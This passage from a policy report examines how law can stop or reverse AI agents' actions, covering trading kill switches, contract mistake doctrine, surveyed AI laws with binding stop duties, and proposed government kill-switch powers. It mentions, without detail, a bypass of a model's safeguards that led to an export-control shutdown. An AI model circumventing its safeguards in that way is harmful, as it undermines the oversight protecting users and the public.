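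The kill function works only on orders that have not yet led to a trade. EU law requires exchanges to be able to cancel or correct completed trades in exceptional cases, so the power to reverse a trade lies with the exchange, not the firm that made the mistake. No rule requires anyone to trace what other investors did in response to the faulty prices.

These rules would be hard to extend to chains in general. Traders send their orders in standard formats to a small number of regulated markets, so one command can cancel all of them. The retailer's supplier, carrier and advertisers share no system that would let the retailer cancel everything with one command. The retailer could still adopt the counter and the records, which depend only on its own software.

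### Contracts made by software

Contract law determines whether the retailer can cancel its order. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under the Act, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms.

Section 10 lets an individual undo certain errors. Suppose a shop owner orders from a supplier's automated website and types 600 instead of 60. She can withdraw from the order if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error and she does three things:

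1. She promptly tells the supplier about the error and that she did not mean to place this order.
2. She takes reasonable steps to return the goods, following the supplier's reasonable instructions.
3. She has not used the goods or benefited from them.

The contract cannot take this right away, and the shop owner keeps it even if the supplier has already relied on the order. If the supplier has packed and shipped 600 units, it may have to bear that cost, which it could have avoided by showing a confirmation page. If the supplier did show one, the shop owner has no right to withdraw under this provision.

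The retailer's situation is different because no individual made an error in dealing with the supplier's software. The official comment on section 10 calls an error by an electronic agent a "system error" and generally leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake, under which the retailer would have a weak case. US courts usually release a party from its own mistake only if the other side had reason to know of it or caused it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The more the supplier has spent on the order, the harder it is to call enforcement unconscionable. A court can also release the retailer on condition that it pays those costs.

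The kind of error also matters. If the ordering agent had misread a forecast of 1,000 as 6,000, that would be a mistake about an existing fact. But a wrong prediction of future sales generally does not count as a mistake, so the retailer would probably have to pay or negotiate.

A company that reverses a transaction without the right to do so can make its position worse. In 2017, a configuration error disabled a program that quoted prices on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, leaving few offers on the market. Other Quoine software then calculated that some customers' collateral no longer covered their loans, and automatically closed their positions. The only available seller was a program run by the trading firm B2C2, which sold those customers ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine's staff noticed and reversed the trades the next day.

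Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine breached its contract by reversing the trades, because its terms made completed trades irreversible. The court rejected the defence of mistake after considering what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, since a program cannot know anything. One judge dissented and would have allowed the reversal, reasoning that anyone who had seen the price would have recognised the error.

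The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed such cases in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that it was unexpected. A price of 250 times the market rate might well meet both conditions. The retailer would struggle to show that it could not have expected its agent's order, because it should expect the agent to order whatever the forecast says. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

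### Forty AI rules, seven with a binding stop

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make a stop possible, in only seven:

| Law | Binding stop |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers must build in a means of interruption, and users must suspend risky systems. |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. |
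| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation after an investigation. |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can require a suspension. |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Providers must stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service. |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and keep the records. |
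| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI content. |

None of the forty fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. China's record-keeping requirement partly covers what they must preserve. Coordination matters because one company may run the model, another the harness and a third the servers.

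The count of seven in forty slightly understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws about companion chatbots. If they counted as one, the result would be seven in 28. The list also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which could hardly impose a binding legal duty. But the seven include the EU duties that do not apply until 2027 or later.

Perez's survey of seven laws written for AI leaves out rules for existing activities that now use AI, such as trading. His finding therefore applies only to laws written for AI. Trading rules cover coordination and restarting better than any of the seven, so a legislator who wants a model could find one in older law.

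### Perez's proposals

Perez proposes requiring everyone who controls part of an agentic system to maintain a way to stop that part, under a joint plan they make before the system goes into use. In an emergency, a public authority could order them to halt a specific activity. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting. Affected companies could have an order reviewed promptly.

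He also wants stop commands to be authenticated by a mechanism the agent cannot influence. He would have organisations that use AI report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, whereas the AI Act requires them to inform the provider first.

Most of these measures would make it easier to stop an agent but not to reverse its actions. One exception is a proposal to delay when some actions become final. The law could require a bank to hold a transfer before settling it, or a cloud provider to keep deleted data recoverable for a time, as Railway now does for 48 hours. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. He would also have institutions keep essential records in offline copies that no agent can change, and test whether those copies can be restored. These two proposals would probably have helped PocketOS most, because its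 agent acted too fast for any order to stop it.

### Can a power to stop do more harm than good?

The strongest objection to such laws is that a broad power to stop AI can itself cause harm, by mistake or through misuse. On 12 June 2026, for example, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and the related Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government relied on export-control law. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

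The government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass. Any business whose agents depended on Fable 5 could have lost them mid-task, leaving no agent to follow up on orders already placed.

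Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it. That supports the objection, but it also supports Perez. The government could already shut down a model, but its method was blunt because the law behind it concerns foreign access rather than dangerous systems. A purpose-built power could have targeted the bypass and set out in advance what Anthropic had to do to resume service.

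The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down its AI after certain incidents. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concerns about how this would affect businesses that rely on the models. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the AI.

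A quick appeal would limit the damage from a wrongful order but could not undo it, because customers' work would already have stopped. A narrow order is therefore better protection. If the authority can halt one agent's payments without shutting down the model behind it, a mistake affects one company instead of every user. But the authority must first know which system is doing the harm, and in the attack on Hugging Face, finding that out took days.
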